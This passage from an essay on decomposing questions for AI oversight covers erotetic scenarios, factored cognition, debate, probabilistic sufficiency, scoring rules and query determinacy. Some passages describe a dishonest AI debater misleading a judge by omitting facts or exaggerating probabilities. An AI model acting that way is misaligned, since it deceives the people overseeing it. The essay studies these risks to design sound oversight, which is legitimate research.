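Reducibility fixes the whole list of subquestions in advance. A person questioning a model would more naturally decide what to ask next after hearing the last answer. Wiśniewski represents such plans as *erotetic search scenarios*. One for the bridge looks like this:

```
May the truck cross?
└─ Was the original rating 44 or 30?
   ├─ 30: the truck may not cross
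   └─ 44: Has the authority cut it by 10 tonnes?
          ├─ yes: the truck may not cross
          └─ no:  the truck may cross
```

Every path starts with the main question and ends with a direct answer to it. The tree branches only where somebody asks a question, with one branch for each direct answer, so the questioner always knows how to continue. Each new question must follow, by erotetic implication, from an earlier question on the path together with the premises and the answers so far. The formal scenario also includes the intermediate questions from the detour, but the diagram omits them because nobody asks them.

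Adaptive questioning saves time, and it also lets the judge ask questions that make sense only after certain answers. Suppose the authority's cuts can be either 2 or 10 tonnes. After learning that the original rating was 44 and that there has been a cut, the judge should ask, "Was it 2 tonnes or 10?" Putting that question on a fixed list would violate the soundness condition, because the question has no true answer if there was no cut. A scenario can include it on the branch where an earlier answer has established that there was a cut. A fixed list would need different wording, such as "Was there a 2-tonne cut?" and "Was there a 10-tonne cut?"

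Someone with a scenario for one of the subquestions can also expand the original scenario by inserting theirs where that subquestion occurs. Suppose the subquestion is whether any of three inspection reports led to a cut. The judge reads the reports one by one and stops at the first that did. Whatever followed "yes" in the old tree then follows that report. The judge reaches "no" only after reading all three.

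Wiśniewski proves that if the main question is sound and the premises are true, at least one path in the scenario contains only true statements and ends in a true answer. He calls this the *golden path* property. The questioner stays on that path only if the answers are right. A wrong answer can also determine which other answers anybody sees. If someone misreads an original rating of 44 as 30, the judge refuses the truck immediately and never asks about the cut.

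The definition of a scenario does little to rule out padding. Wiśniewski bars any auxiliary question with the same set of direct answers as the main question, but this compares only the wording of the answers, so in his standard scenario for a negated question, the only question asked is the same one without the negation. He also singles out scenarios in which the final answer needs every statement on its path, which would exclude the rain question. He says his example scenarios meet this condition, but one with the same shape as the bridge tree doesn't. On the bridge tree's path through "44" and "cut", the cut alone is enough to refuse the truck. The original rating was still worth asking about, because the judge didn't yet know there had been a cut.

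His practical advice is much closer to what an overseer needs than his definitions are. He recommends building a scenario around questions whose answers people can establish with the means available, and he expects logicians to need help from experts in the subject. This still leaves open how to recognise such questions.

### What should "simpler" mean?

The number of possible answers is a poor guide to a question's difficulty. "Does anything else bar this truck?" has only two possible answers, but it may be the hardest question in the bridge example. Total work affects the cost of oversight, but whether the judge can answer the subquestions depends on how hard each one is. Looking up a hundred register entries takes longer than making one expert judgement, yet a judge with no expertise can do every lookup.

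Rafael Harth's essay sequence *Factored Cognition*, which shares its name with Ought's project, begins with a formal model and then examines the human's part in the process. Harth gives each statement s a number d(s) for how hard it is for a particular person to verify, scaled so that the person can verify any statement with a difficulty of at most 1. An *explanation* of a statement is a list of other statements, the last of which is that the rest together imply the original. For the truck, the list would be that the original rating was 44, that the authority has not cut it, and that these two facts imply that the truck may cross. The step from subanswers to main answer is therefore another statement with its own difficulty, which the judge may have to verify.

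Harth uses this to describe an idealised debate. One system gives an answer and an explanation. An opponent points to any statement in the explanation, and the first system either explains that statement in turn or stops. If it stops, the judge tries to verify the statement, and the first system loses if the judge is unsure. A capable opponent heads for the hardest leaf, so the first system should choose the tree whose hardest leaf is as easy as possible. It can successfully defend a true answer when

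min over trees T of (max over leaves s of T of d(s)) ≤ 1.

Harth proves an equivalent condition using a collection of statements. The collection starts with the statements that the judge can verify directly, and repeatedly grows to include every statement with an explanation made up only of statements already in it. The idealised debate succeeds on exactly the questions whose correct answers end up in the collection. The proof is by induction on the depth of the tree. If every statement in an explanation has a suitable tree, joining those trees gives a suitable tree for the statement explained. Conversely, removing the top of a suitable tree leaves suitable trees for the statements below.

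Because the formula takes a maximum, adding twenty easy leaves to a tree doesn't compensate for one the judge can't handle. The model specifies what makes a set of subquestions useful, but it can't be used to test a set in advance, because d(s) stands for what the judge can do and nobody knows its value beforehand. The model also covers only an honest defence of a true answer, so a dishonest system might be able to win as well.

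Harth counts a piece of thinking as a *subproblem* to the extent that the part of its solution relevant to the whole problem is short, and people could observe that length. Thinking about a chess position for an hour produces many half-formed ideas that are hard to summarise. Working out whether one bishop move is any good may take just as long, but the result fits into a few words. Similarly, when a software project of 900,000 lines is split among three teams, each team can ignore most of the others' code if a short specification describes how the parts connect.

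One reader objected that long outputs can be easy to combine. For example, two subproblems might each produce a long string of bits, when solving the main problem only requires comparing the strings position by position. Harth replied that one could instead solve the first half of the comparison and then the second, which halves the length of each subanswer. He conceded that these problems might be harder, and that the objection might mean his account wasn't quite right.

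A more basic difficulty for oversight is that the main question itself often has a very short answer. "The truck may cross" is as brief as any subanswer, so a preference for short answers would favour the trivial decomposition. The length of a subanswer affects how easily a person can use it, which matters when somebody has to combine ten of them, but it doesn't show whether the judge can tell if the subanswer is right.

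The amount of context the judge needs is a better guide. Harth splits a proof from linear algebra into seven claims. One is that λ² + λ + 1 equals (λ + ½)² + ¾, which anybody who remembers school algebra can check without knowing what the proof is about. The last is that the earlier claims prove a certain operator isn't "nilpotent", which the judge can't assess without learning what the word means. An opponent would choose a claim like the last one. Context also works as a guide for the bridge, where reading the sign requires almost none but ruling out every other restriction might require the whole file.

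But a judge can have all the necessary context and still be wrong. The judges in Ought's film-review experiment saw the claim and its subclaims and still accepted the inference about the political film. A gap can be easy to overlook even in an argument a few lines long. Harth's d(s) doesn't capture this kind of error, because it measures how hard a true statement is to verify, and that inference was invalid. So a subquestion that needs little context is a reasonable candidate for a leaf, but we can only tell whether judges decide such questions correctly from their record on similar ones.

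### Who finds the decomposition?

An easy decomposition may exist even if nobody can find it. In Harth's idealised debate, the first system already knows the answer and can search all possible explanations for the easiest one. In amplification, a person must choose subquestions while still trying to understand the problem. Harth describes debate as roughly amplification plus an oracle that supplies decompositions.

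One of his toy examples shows that the gap can be arbitrarily large. A true statement has n possible explanations, of which one is trivial to verify and the rest are hopelessly hard. The person can examine 100 of them at random. With 10,000 explanations, the chance of finding the easy one is 1%, and it shrinks towards zero as n grows, while the ideal debater finds it every time. This also happens in real mathematics. Someone who doesn't know the standard proof that there are infinitely many primes probably won't think to ask whether any finite list of primes can be extended, which is the question someone who knows the proof will ask.

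Harth gives two reasons why help from other people or models might not close the gap. One is that good subquestions tend to come from the answers to earlier, worse ones. If each question adds a fixed fraction c to a person's current understanding, then after t questions their understanding has grown by a factor of (1 + c)^t. Somebody with a hundred years has time for millions of rounds, but somebody with an hour has time for few, even if each reply is perfect. The other is that helpers can share what they find only through short messages. A helper may leave out something vital to the main question because it has no bearing on the subquestion, like the person who sees the later cut printed in the register and reports only "44".

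These arguments make Harth pessimistic about amplification and moderately optimistic about debate, though he assumes that a debating system can find and explain the decomposition it needs (a later section covers subquestions too hard for the model itself). A reviewer of the sequence was less pessimistic about amplification because it aims to imitate trees of perhaps 2¹⁰⁰ people, and a tree that size could try huge numbers of decompositions without any single person having a good idea. Harth excludes such exhaustive search because he thinks no model could learn to imitate it. They therefore disagree largely about how much of the search a trained model can reproduce without carrying it out.

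## What if the answers only make the main answer probable?

A single exception, however unlikely, defeats logical sufficiency, and most decompositions of real questions allow some exception. But a judge who knows that the authority seldom lowers a rating still learns a good deal from "the original rating was 44", even though that answer doesn't settle whether the truck may cross.

### Measuring the doubt that remains

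Information theory provides a way to measure how much the judge has learned. Starting from the same partitions as Groenendijk and Stokhof, van Rooij (2009), in *Comparing questions and answers*, adds probabilities and measures the value of questions by *conditional entropy*. The entropy of a main question M is

H(M) = Σ P(m) log₂ (1/P(m)),

where the sum runs over its possible answers m. A yes/no question has an entropy of 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain. If S stands for all the subanswers together, the conditional entropy is the average uncertainty left after learning them:

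H(M | S) = Σ P(s) H(M | S = s).

Suppose the judge thinks that the two original ratings are equally likely, and that there is a 10% chance of a cut in either case. The truck question then looks like this:

| What the judge asks | Average uncertainty left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.99 bits |
| Only whether there was a cut | 0.90 bits |
| Only the original rating | 0.23 bits |
| Both | 0 bits |

The question about the rating removes most of the uncertainty, and the question about the cut removes very little.

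A conditional entropy of zero means that every combination of subanswers that could occur makes one main answer certain. If the judge gives every world in K a nonzero probability, this is the same condition as logical sufficiency. A world that the judge gives zero probability has no effect on the entropy, so wrongly ruling out a world has the same effect as a false premise in K.

Because conditional entropy is an average, it can also hide which cases remain in doubt. The 0.23 bits in the table come from averaging 0.47 bits when the original rating is 44 and zero when it is 30. All the remaining doubt therefore concerns cases in which the judge is inclined to let the truck cross, and wrongly letting it cross is the more dangerous mistake. Entropy does not distinguish between the two mistakes, and van Rooij argues that a measure of questions should generally also account for what is at stake.

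Adding premises also becomes riskier, because an extra premise can destroy probable support, though it never destroys logical sufficiency. An original rating of 44 makes it 90% likely that the truck may cross, and learning that there was a cut reduces this to zero. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, points out that one further premise can reduce the probability of any conclusion that is less than certain to zero, and that an opponent in a debate might choose the premise for that purpose. In oversight, a dishonest system could do the reverse by mentioning the rating and leaving out the cut.

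### When the evidence itself leaves doubt

Statisticians use the word "sufficient" differently. In their sense, a summary of some evidence is sufficient for a question if, once somebody knows the summary, the rest of the evidence wouldn't change the probability of any answer. If E is all the available evidence, subanswers S drawn from it are *statistically sufficient* for M when

P(M | S, E) = P(M | S).

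Suppose the judge knows that the original rating was 44, but a fire has destroyed the records of later cuts. Three clerks try to remember, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The judge starts with even odds that the rating was cut. If two clerks remember no cut and one remembers a cut, the probability that there was no cut is 80%. It doesn't matter which clerk disagrees, so "How many clerks remember a cut?" is statistically sufficient, even though the answer leaves a 20% chance that the truck is too heavy.

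The answer to "Do most of the clerks remember a cut?" is not statistically sufficient. It is "no" whether two of the three clerks or all three say there was no cut, but the probability of no cut is 80% in the first case and over 98% in the second. A judge who hears only the majority view has to use about 90% for both.

Some of the judge's remaining uncertainty would be there even after reading all the evidence, and the rest comes from reducing the evidence to subanswers. Better subquestions about the same evidence can remove only the second part. A logically sufficient decomposition is always statistically sufficient, because it leaves no doubt for more evidence to reduce, but the count of clerks shows that the converse is false. A statistically sufficient decomposition isn't necessarily useful either, since giving the judge the entire file is also statistically sufficient.

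### Many likely answers, one unlikely conjunction

The subanswers may also be wrong. If 20 subanswers are each 99% likely to be right and their errors are independent, the probability that all are right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. For 100 subanswers, it is about 37%. The probability falls faster when the answers are less reliable. Silva calculates in *The Lockean Thesis* that 12 independent claims, each 90% probable, are all true with a probability of only about 28%.

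To be 95% sure that 100 independent subanswers are all right, a judge would need each one to be about 99.95% reliable. A tree with width 10 and depth 6 has a million leaves, and the same confidence in all of them would require an error rate of at most about one in 20 million answers.

Makinson gives a limit that holds even if the errors are not independent. Call one minus the probability of a claim its improbability. The improbability of a conjunction is at most the sum of the improbabilities of its parts. For two claims x and y, the exact relation is

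imp(x and y) = imp(x) + imp(y) − imp(x or y).

If each of 20 subanswers is 99% likely to be right, the probability that all of them are right is at least 80%, and it can be as high as 99% if the errors always occur together. For 100 such subanswers, the guaranteed minimum is zero, because the 1% chances of error add up to 100%. Makinson calls conjunction a "lossy" rule, like digital image compression. The loss is tolerable if the subanswers are probable enough to begin with and not too many are combined.

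The main answer can still be right when one subanswer is wrong, and a later section explains how much error an aggregation rule can tolerate. But many rules, including the one that lets the truck cross, need several subanswers to be right at once.

### Lotteries and prefaces

Accepting every subanswer as true if its probability meets a set standard, such as 99%, can lead to a contradiction. The philosopher Henry Kyburg published the classic objection in 1961. In a later version that Makinson quotes, a fair lottery has a million tickets and one prize. Each ticket will lose with probability 0.999999, which seems high enough to accept that it will lose. If people who accept two statements must also accept their conjunction, they have to accept that every ticket will lose, although they know that one will win.

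Raising the standard doesn't help, because any threshold short of certainty has the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* explains that for any such threshold s, there is a lottery with enough tickets N that 1 − 1/N ≥ s. A 99% standard fails with 100 tickets, and a 99.9% standard fails with 1,000. Similarly, if an overseer had 100 subanswers and knew only that exactly one was wrong, each would meet the 99% standard even though they couldn't all be right.

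The lottery relies on known odds, but a similar problem arises without any numbers. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, imagines an author who believes every statement in their new book. Readers have found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author also believes this one contains a mistake and says so in the preface. These beliefs can't all be true, yet each seems rational. A large tree is more like this book than the lottery. The judge may have good grounds for accepting every leaf, and past experience may be good grounds for expecting an error somewhere among them.

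Makinson's tentative reply was that each belief can be rational without the whole set being rational. He admitted the unwelcome consequence that the author must change some of the beliefs to make the set rational. In his 2012 paper, he is more tolerant. The author could withdraw the admission, delete statements until the book is very thin, or keep rechecking everything until the effort becomes unbearable. He suggests that people may keep an inconsistent set of beliefs if the inconsistency involves many statements and would be hard to remove, as long as they combine those statements sparingly.

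### Can any rule for accepting answers avoid this?

Kyburg avoided the contradiction by giving up the principle about conjunctions, so a person can accept each statement without accepting their conjunction. But an aggregation rule has to use the subanswers together, so a judge who followed Kyburg could accept every subanswer and still have no verdict on the main question.

Another option is to accept only what is certain. Among the objections reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that someone who gave probability 1 to the claim that Millard Fillmore was the 13th US president should be willing to risk a million dollars to win one dollar on it. Under the standard rule for updating probabilities, no later evidence could change their mind. In oversight, hardly any factual subanswer would be certain enough to accept.

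Some philosophers keep the threshold but add exceptions. Igor Douven proposed that a statement above the threshold is not acceptable if it belongs to a set of such statements, each of which falls to the threshold or below when we assume the others are true. This excludes the lottery statements, but it also excludes everything else that is uncertain. Take any likely but uncertain claim A and a large lottery, and for each ticket form the statement "Either A is false or this ticket will lose." Each of these statements is very likely, but because one ticket must win, they can all be true only if A is false. So A and these statements together form a set of the kind Douven's proposal excludes. *Generalizing the Lottery Paradox* (Douven and Williamson, 2006) shows that a broad class of similar repairs also amounts to requiring a probability of 1.

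Hannes Leitgeb proposes a threshold that depends on the context. A person may believe a claim only if it would remain likely after they learned anything compatible with their beliefs. Under this rule, nobody may believe that ticket 1 will lose, because if they learned that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2, its chance of losing would fall to one half. However, the verdict depends on how people divide up the possibilities. If they distinguish only between "ticket 1 wins" and "another ticket wins", they may believe that ticket 1 will lose. This should worry an overseer, because whoever chooses the subquestions can influence that division.

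Under Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly's rule, a person instead rules out a complete answer to a question if another complete answer is more than t times as likely. In a fair lottery, nobody rules out any ticket, because all the tickets are equally likely to win. A judge could apply this rule to the main question without first deciding which subanswers to treat as true.

Richard Jeffrey's reply is the most radical. He would stop sorting claims into accepted and rejected and use only probabilities. This is probably the most practical reply for a tree of subquestions, because each subanswer keeps its probability as it moves up the tree, and the judge applies a standard only once, to the main answer.

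Even then, a high probability may not be enough. Silva describes the view that even strong evidence doesn't always justify belief if it is merely statistical. A judge who knows the bridge's original rating and how often ratings are cut may be 90% sure that the truck can cross, even if the judge hasn't looked for any record of a cut to this bridge's rating. Using probabilities throughout also requires the judge to know how likely the subanswers are to all be true together, which their separate probabilities don't determine.

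### When one answer depends on another

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, encountered this problem when they tested debate with human debaters and judges, mainly on physics questions. In their example, a dishonest debater argues that the honest answer is wrong if claims A and B are both true. The honest debater has other reasons to trust the honest answer, so is confident that A and B can't both be true, but doesn't know which one is false. If someone asks about each claim separately, the honest debater can only give each a 50% probability.

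A judge who multiplied these figures would put the chance that both claims are true at 25%, while the honest debater puts it at 0%. Two claims that are each 50% likely can have any joint probability from 0% to 50%, so the judge can't work out the honest debater's view from the separate figures.

Barnes and Christiano's remedy is to condition each answer on the earlier ones. When one debater writes a series of questions, both debaters answer each question on the assumption that the author's own answers to the previous questions are right. The honest debater now says that A is 50% likely, and that B is 0% likely if A is true. The judge can safely multiply these figures, because

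P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

holds whether or not the claims are independent. A longer series works in the same way, with each new answer conditional on all the earlier ones.

Dependence between errors can strengthen or weaken the support for a conclusion. If the same careful clerk made 20 register entries, the errors may cluster in the few weeks when the clerk was ill. All 20 entries will then be right more often than the 82% expected if errors were independent. But three clerks who all heard the same rumour provide much weaker evidence than three who remember independently. The research papers in Bowkis and colleagues' example are weaker evidence for the same reason, because they all rest on one assumption.

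Conditional answers are harder to check than ordinary ones, because if A turns out to be false, finding out whether B is true doesn't show whether the stated probability of B *given A* was reasonable. The remedy also assumes that the debaters' probabilities are consistent with each other, and a later section looks at whether trained models' probabilities are. It lets the honest debater express that A and B conflict, but it doesn't help anyone find out which of them is false.

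### Why debaters shouldn't just try to win

Debaters who state probabilities also need a reason to state them honestly, and wanting to win the debate is a poor incentive for honesty. Suppose a claim is 98% likely to be true, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever gave the true answer the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that training debaters to win as often as possible would teach them to be dishonest.

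They therefore use a *proper scoring rule*, under which debaters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. A simple example is the logarithmic rule. A debater who gives a claim the probability p scores log₂ p if it is true and log₂(1 − p) if it is false. If the debater believes that the probability is q, the expected score is

q log₂ p + (1 − q) log₂(1 − p),

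which is highest when p = q. Under this rule, the dishonest debater scores about 0.03 bits more than the honest one when the claim is true, but 7.6 bits less when it is false. With a 98% chance of the small gain and a 2% chance of the large loss, exaggerating costs about 0.12 bits on average. Barnes and Christiano train debaters to maximise this kind of expected score instead of their chance of winning.

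Under the logarithmic rule, someone who knows the subanswers and states the correct probabilities for the main question has an expected score of −H(M | S), the negative of the conditional entropy. This is the highest expected score anyone can get by relying on the subanswers alone. If the subanswers leave half a bit of uncertainty, for example, it is −0.5 bits.

But scoring requires someone to decide whether each claim is true, and in a debate the judge does this. In some of the honest arguments Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the largest disagreement about any leaf was between probabilities of roughly 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater, which they thought was probably too much to expect.

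### Judging a decomposition by its results

A simpler approach is to check whether a decomposition helps someone reach the right answer. Khan, Kumar BG and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Question Decomposition for Zero-Shot VQA*, do this with models that answer questions about images. They find it hard to make precise what it means for subquestions to be simpler than the main question and logically related to it, so they define a good decomposition by its effect. Let f be a model, v an image, q a question about it, a the correct answer, and D a set of subquestions with their answers. D is good if

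p_f(a | v, q) < p_f(a | v, q, D),

that is, if seeing D makes the model give the correct answer a higher probability. In practice, they use a stricter test, which is whether the model gives the correct answer after seeing D. This makes sense for improving a system's accuracy, just as amplification needs only subanswers that help at all. It is less suitable for an overseer, because a decomposition can help without supporting the answer.

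Their own experiments show how. They used about 22,000 questions that require some reasoning, for which people had written easier subquestions. For example, "Can I eat this banana?" came with a question about the banana's colour. A model with 3 billion parameters answered 79% of the main questions correctly by itself and 88.6% when it also saw the subquestions and their correct answers. It scored 84.9% when the researchers scrambled the words, and 83.3% when they left out the answers. Khan and colleagues reasonably take these drops as evidence that the model wasn't merely reacting to particular words. But unanswered subquestions rule out no possible worlds, and they still produced almost half of the improvement.

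The subquestions themselves probably contained clues about the images, since the people who wrote them were describing what a viewer would need to notice. A 13-billion-parameter model without access to the images improved from 63.8% to 75.2% when given the subquestions without their answers.

The results were stranger when models wrote the subquestions. On a test of whether a caption described an image, a model with 13 billion parameters got 46.5% right, slightly worse than guessing. Khan and colleagues then gave it subquestions from much smaller models. Many of these were gibberish, but the larger model corrected over 30% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy rose to almost 69% in the best case. On a yes/no question, changing a wrong answer always makes it right, whatever prompted the change. This can't fully explain the gain, because reversing every answer would have raised accuracy only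 to 53.5%. Still, it is hard to see how gibberish could have supported the answers.

Subquestions can also lead a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Khan and colleagues found that, with one combination of models, subquestions corrected about 10% of the wrong answers on a dataset but spoiled 53% of the right ones. They therefore recommend using subquestions only when the model has low confidence in its first answer.

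In the bridge example, the criterion can both accept an irrelevant subquestion and reject a relevant one. Suppose the truck may not cross, because the original rating was 44 and the authority has cut it to 34. A model initially favours "yes", but asking it "Is it raining?" happens to change its answer to "no". The rain question passes, although the weather has nothing to do with the weight limit. The subanswer "44" is correct and relevant, but with the probabilities used earlier, it reduces the chance of the right main answer from 55% to 10%. The rating question therefore fails on its own, even though it belongs to a sufficient pair.

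Averaging over many cases would solve the problem with the rating question. If a model always gave the correct probabilities for the information it had, true subanswers would never worsen its average logarithmic score, and the improvement would equal the reduction in entropy. But averaging doesn't exclude the rain question if the model keeps responding to it in a way that happens to help. The criterion also requires knowing the correct main answer, so an overseer can use it only on questions already settled by other means.

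## How can sufficiency be tested?

A decomposition can be rejected by finding a single pair of situations in K with the same subanswers but different main answers, so a test of sufficiency doesn't require the correct answer to the main question. Showing that no such pair exists is much harder, and sometimes impossible.

### Searching every case

Propositional logic builds statements from yes/no facts with "and", "or" and "not". A situation is then a list of which facts hold. Three facts allow 8 situations, 30 allow about a billion, and 100 allow about 10³⁰, so nobody can go through them one by one. Programs called SAT solvers can often avoid this by reasoning about many situations at once. For the bridge, r, c and m again stand for a rating of 44, a cut and permission to cross, and primes mark the second situation. To test the question about the original rating on its own, the solver looks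 for a way to make this formula true:

(m ↔ (r ∧ ¬c)) ∧ (m′ ↔ (r′ ∧ ¬c′)) ∧ (r ↔ r′) ∧ m ∧ ¬m′

It finds one, in which the rating is 44 in both situations and there is a cut only in the second. Once (c ↔ c′) is added for the question about the cut, no assignment satisfies the formula, so the two questions together are sufficient.

A pair like this is quick to check, because a computer only has to evaluate each formula in two situations. Testing sufficiency therefore belongs to coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short, easily checked evidence. It is also as hard as any problem in that class. To see why, take any formula φ and a letter s that doesn't occur in it, and let the main question be whether "φ and s" is true, with no subquestions. If φ can never be true, the main answer is always "no", so the empty decomposition is sufficient. If φ is true in some situation, switching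 s on and off there changes the main answer, so the decomposition is not sufficient. A fast test of sufficiency would therefore also be a fast test of whether an arbitrary formula can be true, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. *Views and Queries*, by Nash, Segoufin and Vianu, uses the database construction from which this one is adapted.

An agreed aggregation rule makes the search smaller. The tester needs to find only one situation where the rule gives the wrong main answer, so the formula describes one situation instead of two. The problem is still in coNP, but the test covers the rule that people will use.

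### When no program can decide

Database researchers study the same problem under the name *query determinacy*. A query is a question to a database, and *views* are queries whose answers people can already see. Nash and colleagues say that the views determine another query if any two databases that give the same answers to all the views also give the same answer to that query. This is the earlier definition of sufficiency with databases in place of worlds. Determinacy matters to a company that wants to know whether its stored answers to some queries settle a new one, and to a hospital that wants to be sure the statistics it publishes don't settle a question about a patient.

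*Interpolation and Query Rewriting* (Benedikt, 2026) gives an example from a university. One hidden table lists each professor's ID, surname and department, and another lists each student with their advisor's ID. Users can see only professors' surnames with their departments, and students with their advisors' surnames. These views settle the surname of a given student's advisor, but not which students have an advisor in the history department. Suppose two professors are called Smith, one in history and one in physics, and a student's advisor is Smith. The views are the same whichever Smith it is. If K included the rule that no two professors share a surname, the views would settle which students have an advisor in history.

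Whether a program can run this test on every input depends on which queries are allowed. *Conjunctive queries* use only "and" and "there is some", as in "Is there a professor called Smith who advises a student called Jones?" Nash and colleagues showed that once queries may also use "or", determinacy is undecidable, meaning that no program can give the right answer for every input. This holds even when the views are fixed and only the main query varies. They also found decidable cases, including when conjunctive queries have yes/no answers or when conjunctive views each return a single column.

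They left open the general case of conjunctive queries, which people had been studying since 1985. In *The Hunt for a Red Spider*, Gogacz and Marcinkowski (2015) proved that this case is also undecidable if databases may be infinite. *A Decidable Case of Query Determinacy* (2024) cites their 2016 proof for finite databases and studies a decidable case in which the views only pick out rows and drop columns. *The First Order Truth behind Undecidability of Regular Path Queries Determinacy* (2018) shows undecidability even for quite simple combinations of questions about chains of links, such as whether one item is reachable from another.

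These results depend on databases having no maximum size. If a register can hold at most 100 entries, each from a fixed list of values, there are finitely many registers to compare, so the test is slow but possible. Even without a limit, a tester can search in parallel for a counterexample pair of finite databases and for a proof of sufficiency. Either result is reliable, but because the finite problem is undecidable, neither search ends on some inputs.

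The problem becomes easier when the subanswers are already known. Gogacz and Marcinkowski note that a program can always decide whether particular answers to conjunctive views settle a conjunctive query. Whether the judge approves a list of questions in advance or checks the answers afterward therefore affects what is computable, as well as how many questions the judge has to ask.

### Settling an answer without making it easy to find

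A decomposition can be sufficient even if no simple rule aggregates the answers, so the lack of such a rule is not a reason to reject it. For years, database researchers assumed something close to the opposite. A 1995 paper showed that a program can decide whether a conjunctive query can be rewritten as a conjunctive query over the views. In 2005, Segoufin and Vianu published a proof that such a rewriting exists whenever the views determine the query, which would have made determinacy decidable. Two years later, working with Nash, they found that the proof was wrong and gave a counterexample to the claim.

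In some cases, adding entries to the views' answers removes an answer to the main query. No rule that uses only "and", "or" and "some" can do this, because adding input to such a rule never removes output. Finding a simple rule that works still proves that the decomposition is sufficient, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is insufficient, because the right rule might need a "not" even though none of the questions contains one.

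Applying the right rule can also take a very large amount of computation. Nash and colleagues describe hidden tables that record a program's input, its output and every step in between. A view that confirms the record is correct and reveals the input settles the output, but finding that output may require running the whole program. Since this works for any program that always finishes, they conclude that there is no general limit on how much computation it takes to get from the views to the answer. A decomposition can therefore pass every test of sufficiency and still require more computation than the judge can do.

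A proof of sufficiency helps if someone can find one. Benedikt's general method is to state the required property as an entailment, search for a proof, and extract the rule from the proof using the interpolation theorem mentioned earlier. In the cases he covers, extraction takes time polynomial in the proof's length, so the hard part is finding the proof.

His method also handles databases that people can query only in certain ways. Suppose a web form gives a faculty member's details only to someone who enters that person's employee ID. The form alone can't provide a complete list of faculty members called Smith, but if a staff directory lists everyone's name and ID, a user can find the Smiths' IDs there and enter each one in the form. Similarly, if a judge can look up inspection reports only by report number, it may be worth asking an extra subquestion just to get the numbers.

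### Asking for a counterexample

Questions in ordinary language don't come with a complete list of possible situations, and people rarely write down all of K. The closest equivalent to the formal search is to ask someone to describe a situation in which every subanswer is right but the main answer is wrong. For example, "The rating was 44, but the authority lowered it last spring" is enough to reject the decomposition that asks only about the original rating.

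*Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* (Weir, Sanders et al., 2024) collects many reasoning steps for which a counterexample shows that the premises are insufficient. In one, a model supported the claim that the actor Frank Vincent had appeared in several mob films *by* the director Ralph De Vito. Its premises included that Vincent had appeared in several mob films and that De Vito had directed several. The counterexample is a case in which Vincent's films were not the ones De Vito directed.

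A good counterexample proves that a decomposition is insufficient, but failing to think of one is only weak evidence that it is sufficient, particularly if the person looking also wrote the decomposition. Someone also has to check that the story fits K, and people often disagree about this. For example, the bridge might have collapsed five minutes ago, but that counts against the two subquestions only if the judge wasn't taking an intact bridge for granted. Almost no decomposition in ordinary language is sufficient if every far-fetched story counts, but the test loses its value if people can dismiss a story just by calling it far-fetched. Writing down K before the search makes it harder to adjust the assumptions to suit the result.

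### Giving a fresh answerer only the subanswers

Another test is to give the subanswers to someone who hasn't seen the rest of the evidence and ask them the main question. This catches information that the original answerer knew but left out, such as a later reduction printed beside the rating. Someone given only "44" either says they need more information or wrongly says the truck can cross.

Zhou, Richardson and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Decompose*, ran an experiment close to this while developing DecompEntail, a system that answers questions by generating relevant facts and reasoning from them. They used StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions such as whether the Swiss Guard could fill the chairs of the Virginia General Assembly. People had written subquestions for each one (how many guards are there, and how many seats?) and the facts that answer them, which here are 135 and 140.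 Zhou and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters under four conditions and tested each version with the same kind of information it had trained on:

| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The main question only | 53.3% |
| The subquestions, without answers | 59.7% |
| The subquestions and the facts that answer them | 84.5% |
| The same, with extra training on what follows from what | 90.2% |

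Zhou and colleagues reasonably conclude that combining the facts was a much smaller obstacle than finding them. But the figures don't show how often the facts settled the question, because a model that guesses on a yes/no question is right about half the time. If the model in the last row was always right when the facts were sufficient and guessed otherwise, the facts were sufficient for about 80% of the questions. The same calculation for the row above gives 69%, although the facts were the same. A fresh answerer can therefore give a wrong answer even when the facts are sufficient.

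A right answer can be misleading too. The model in this experiment scored 53.3% on the questions alone, so it knew little. A stronger model might already know the size of the Swiss Guard and answer correctly even if the decomposition was poor. One precaution is to ask the same model the main question without the subanswers, and count only the cases where the subanswers make a difference. Another is to replace real names and figures with invented ones, though this also removes background knowledge that the judge may be entitled to use.

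The complete DecompEntail system had to generate its own facts, which GPT-3 then corrected, and it reached only 70.3% on the same questions. In a check of 20 questions, at least one of the system's attempted decompositions covered everything necessary for 18 of them, but an overseer would still need a way to tell which one.

### Changing one subanswer

A tester can also change one subanswer, leave everything else alone, and see whether the conclusion changes. This shows whether the person or model drawing the conclusion is using the subanswers at all. In the bridge example, it should give these results:

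| Subanswers | Correct conclusion | If the rating changes | If the answer about the cut changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44, not cut | may cross | may not cross | may not cross |
| 44, cut | may not cross | may not cross | may cross |
| 30, not cut | may not cross | may cross | may not cross |
| 30, cut | may not cross | may not cross | may not cross |

If a tester starts with "44, not cut", changes the second answer to "cut", and the model still lets the truck cross, the model is either ignoring that subanswer or using a different rule from the agreed one. But an unchanged conclusion isn't always a fault. Starting from "30, cut", changing either answer alone should make no difference, because the other is enough to keep the truck off the bridge. A tester who tried only that case might decide that both subquestions were irrelevant. To find out what a subquestion contributes, the tester has to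 vary its answer under different answers to the others.

The test also can't detect a missing subquestion. Someone who asked only about the original rating would let the truck cross at 44 and refuse it at 30, so their conclusion changes when it should, even though the decomposition is not sufficient. To find the gap, the tester has to keep the subanswers fixed and change something else, for example by adding a notice to the file that the authority has cut the rating or that the bridge is closed for repairs. If the correct main answer changes while the correct subanswers stay the same, the decomposition is missing something. This is a counterexample search on real documents, and it finds only the kinds of gap that the tester thinks to create.

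A later section covers how trained models respond when their subanswers change.

### Asking whether the premises are enough

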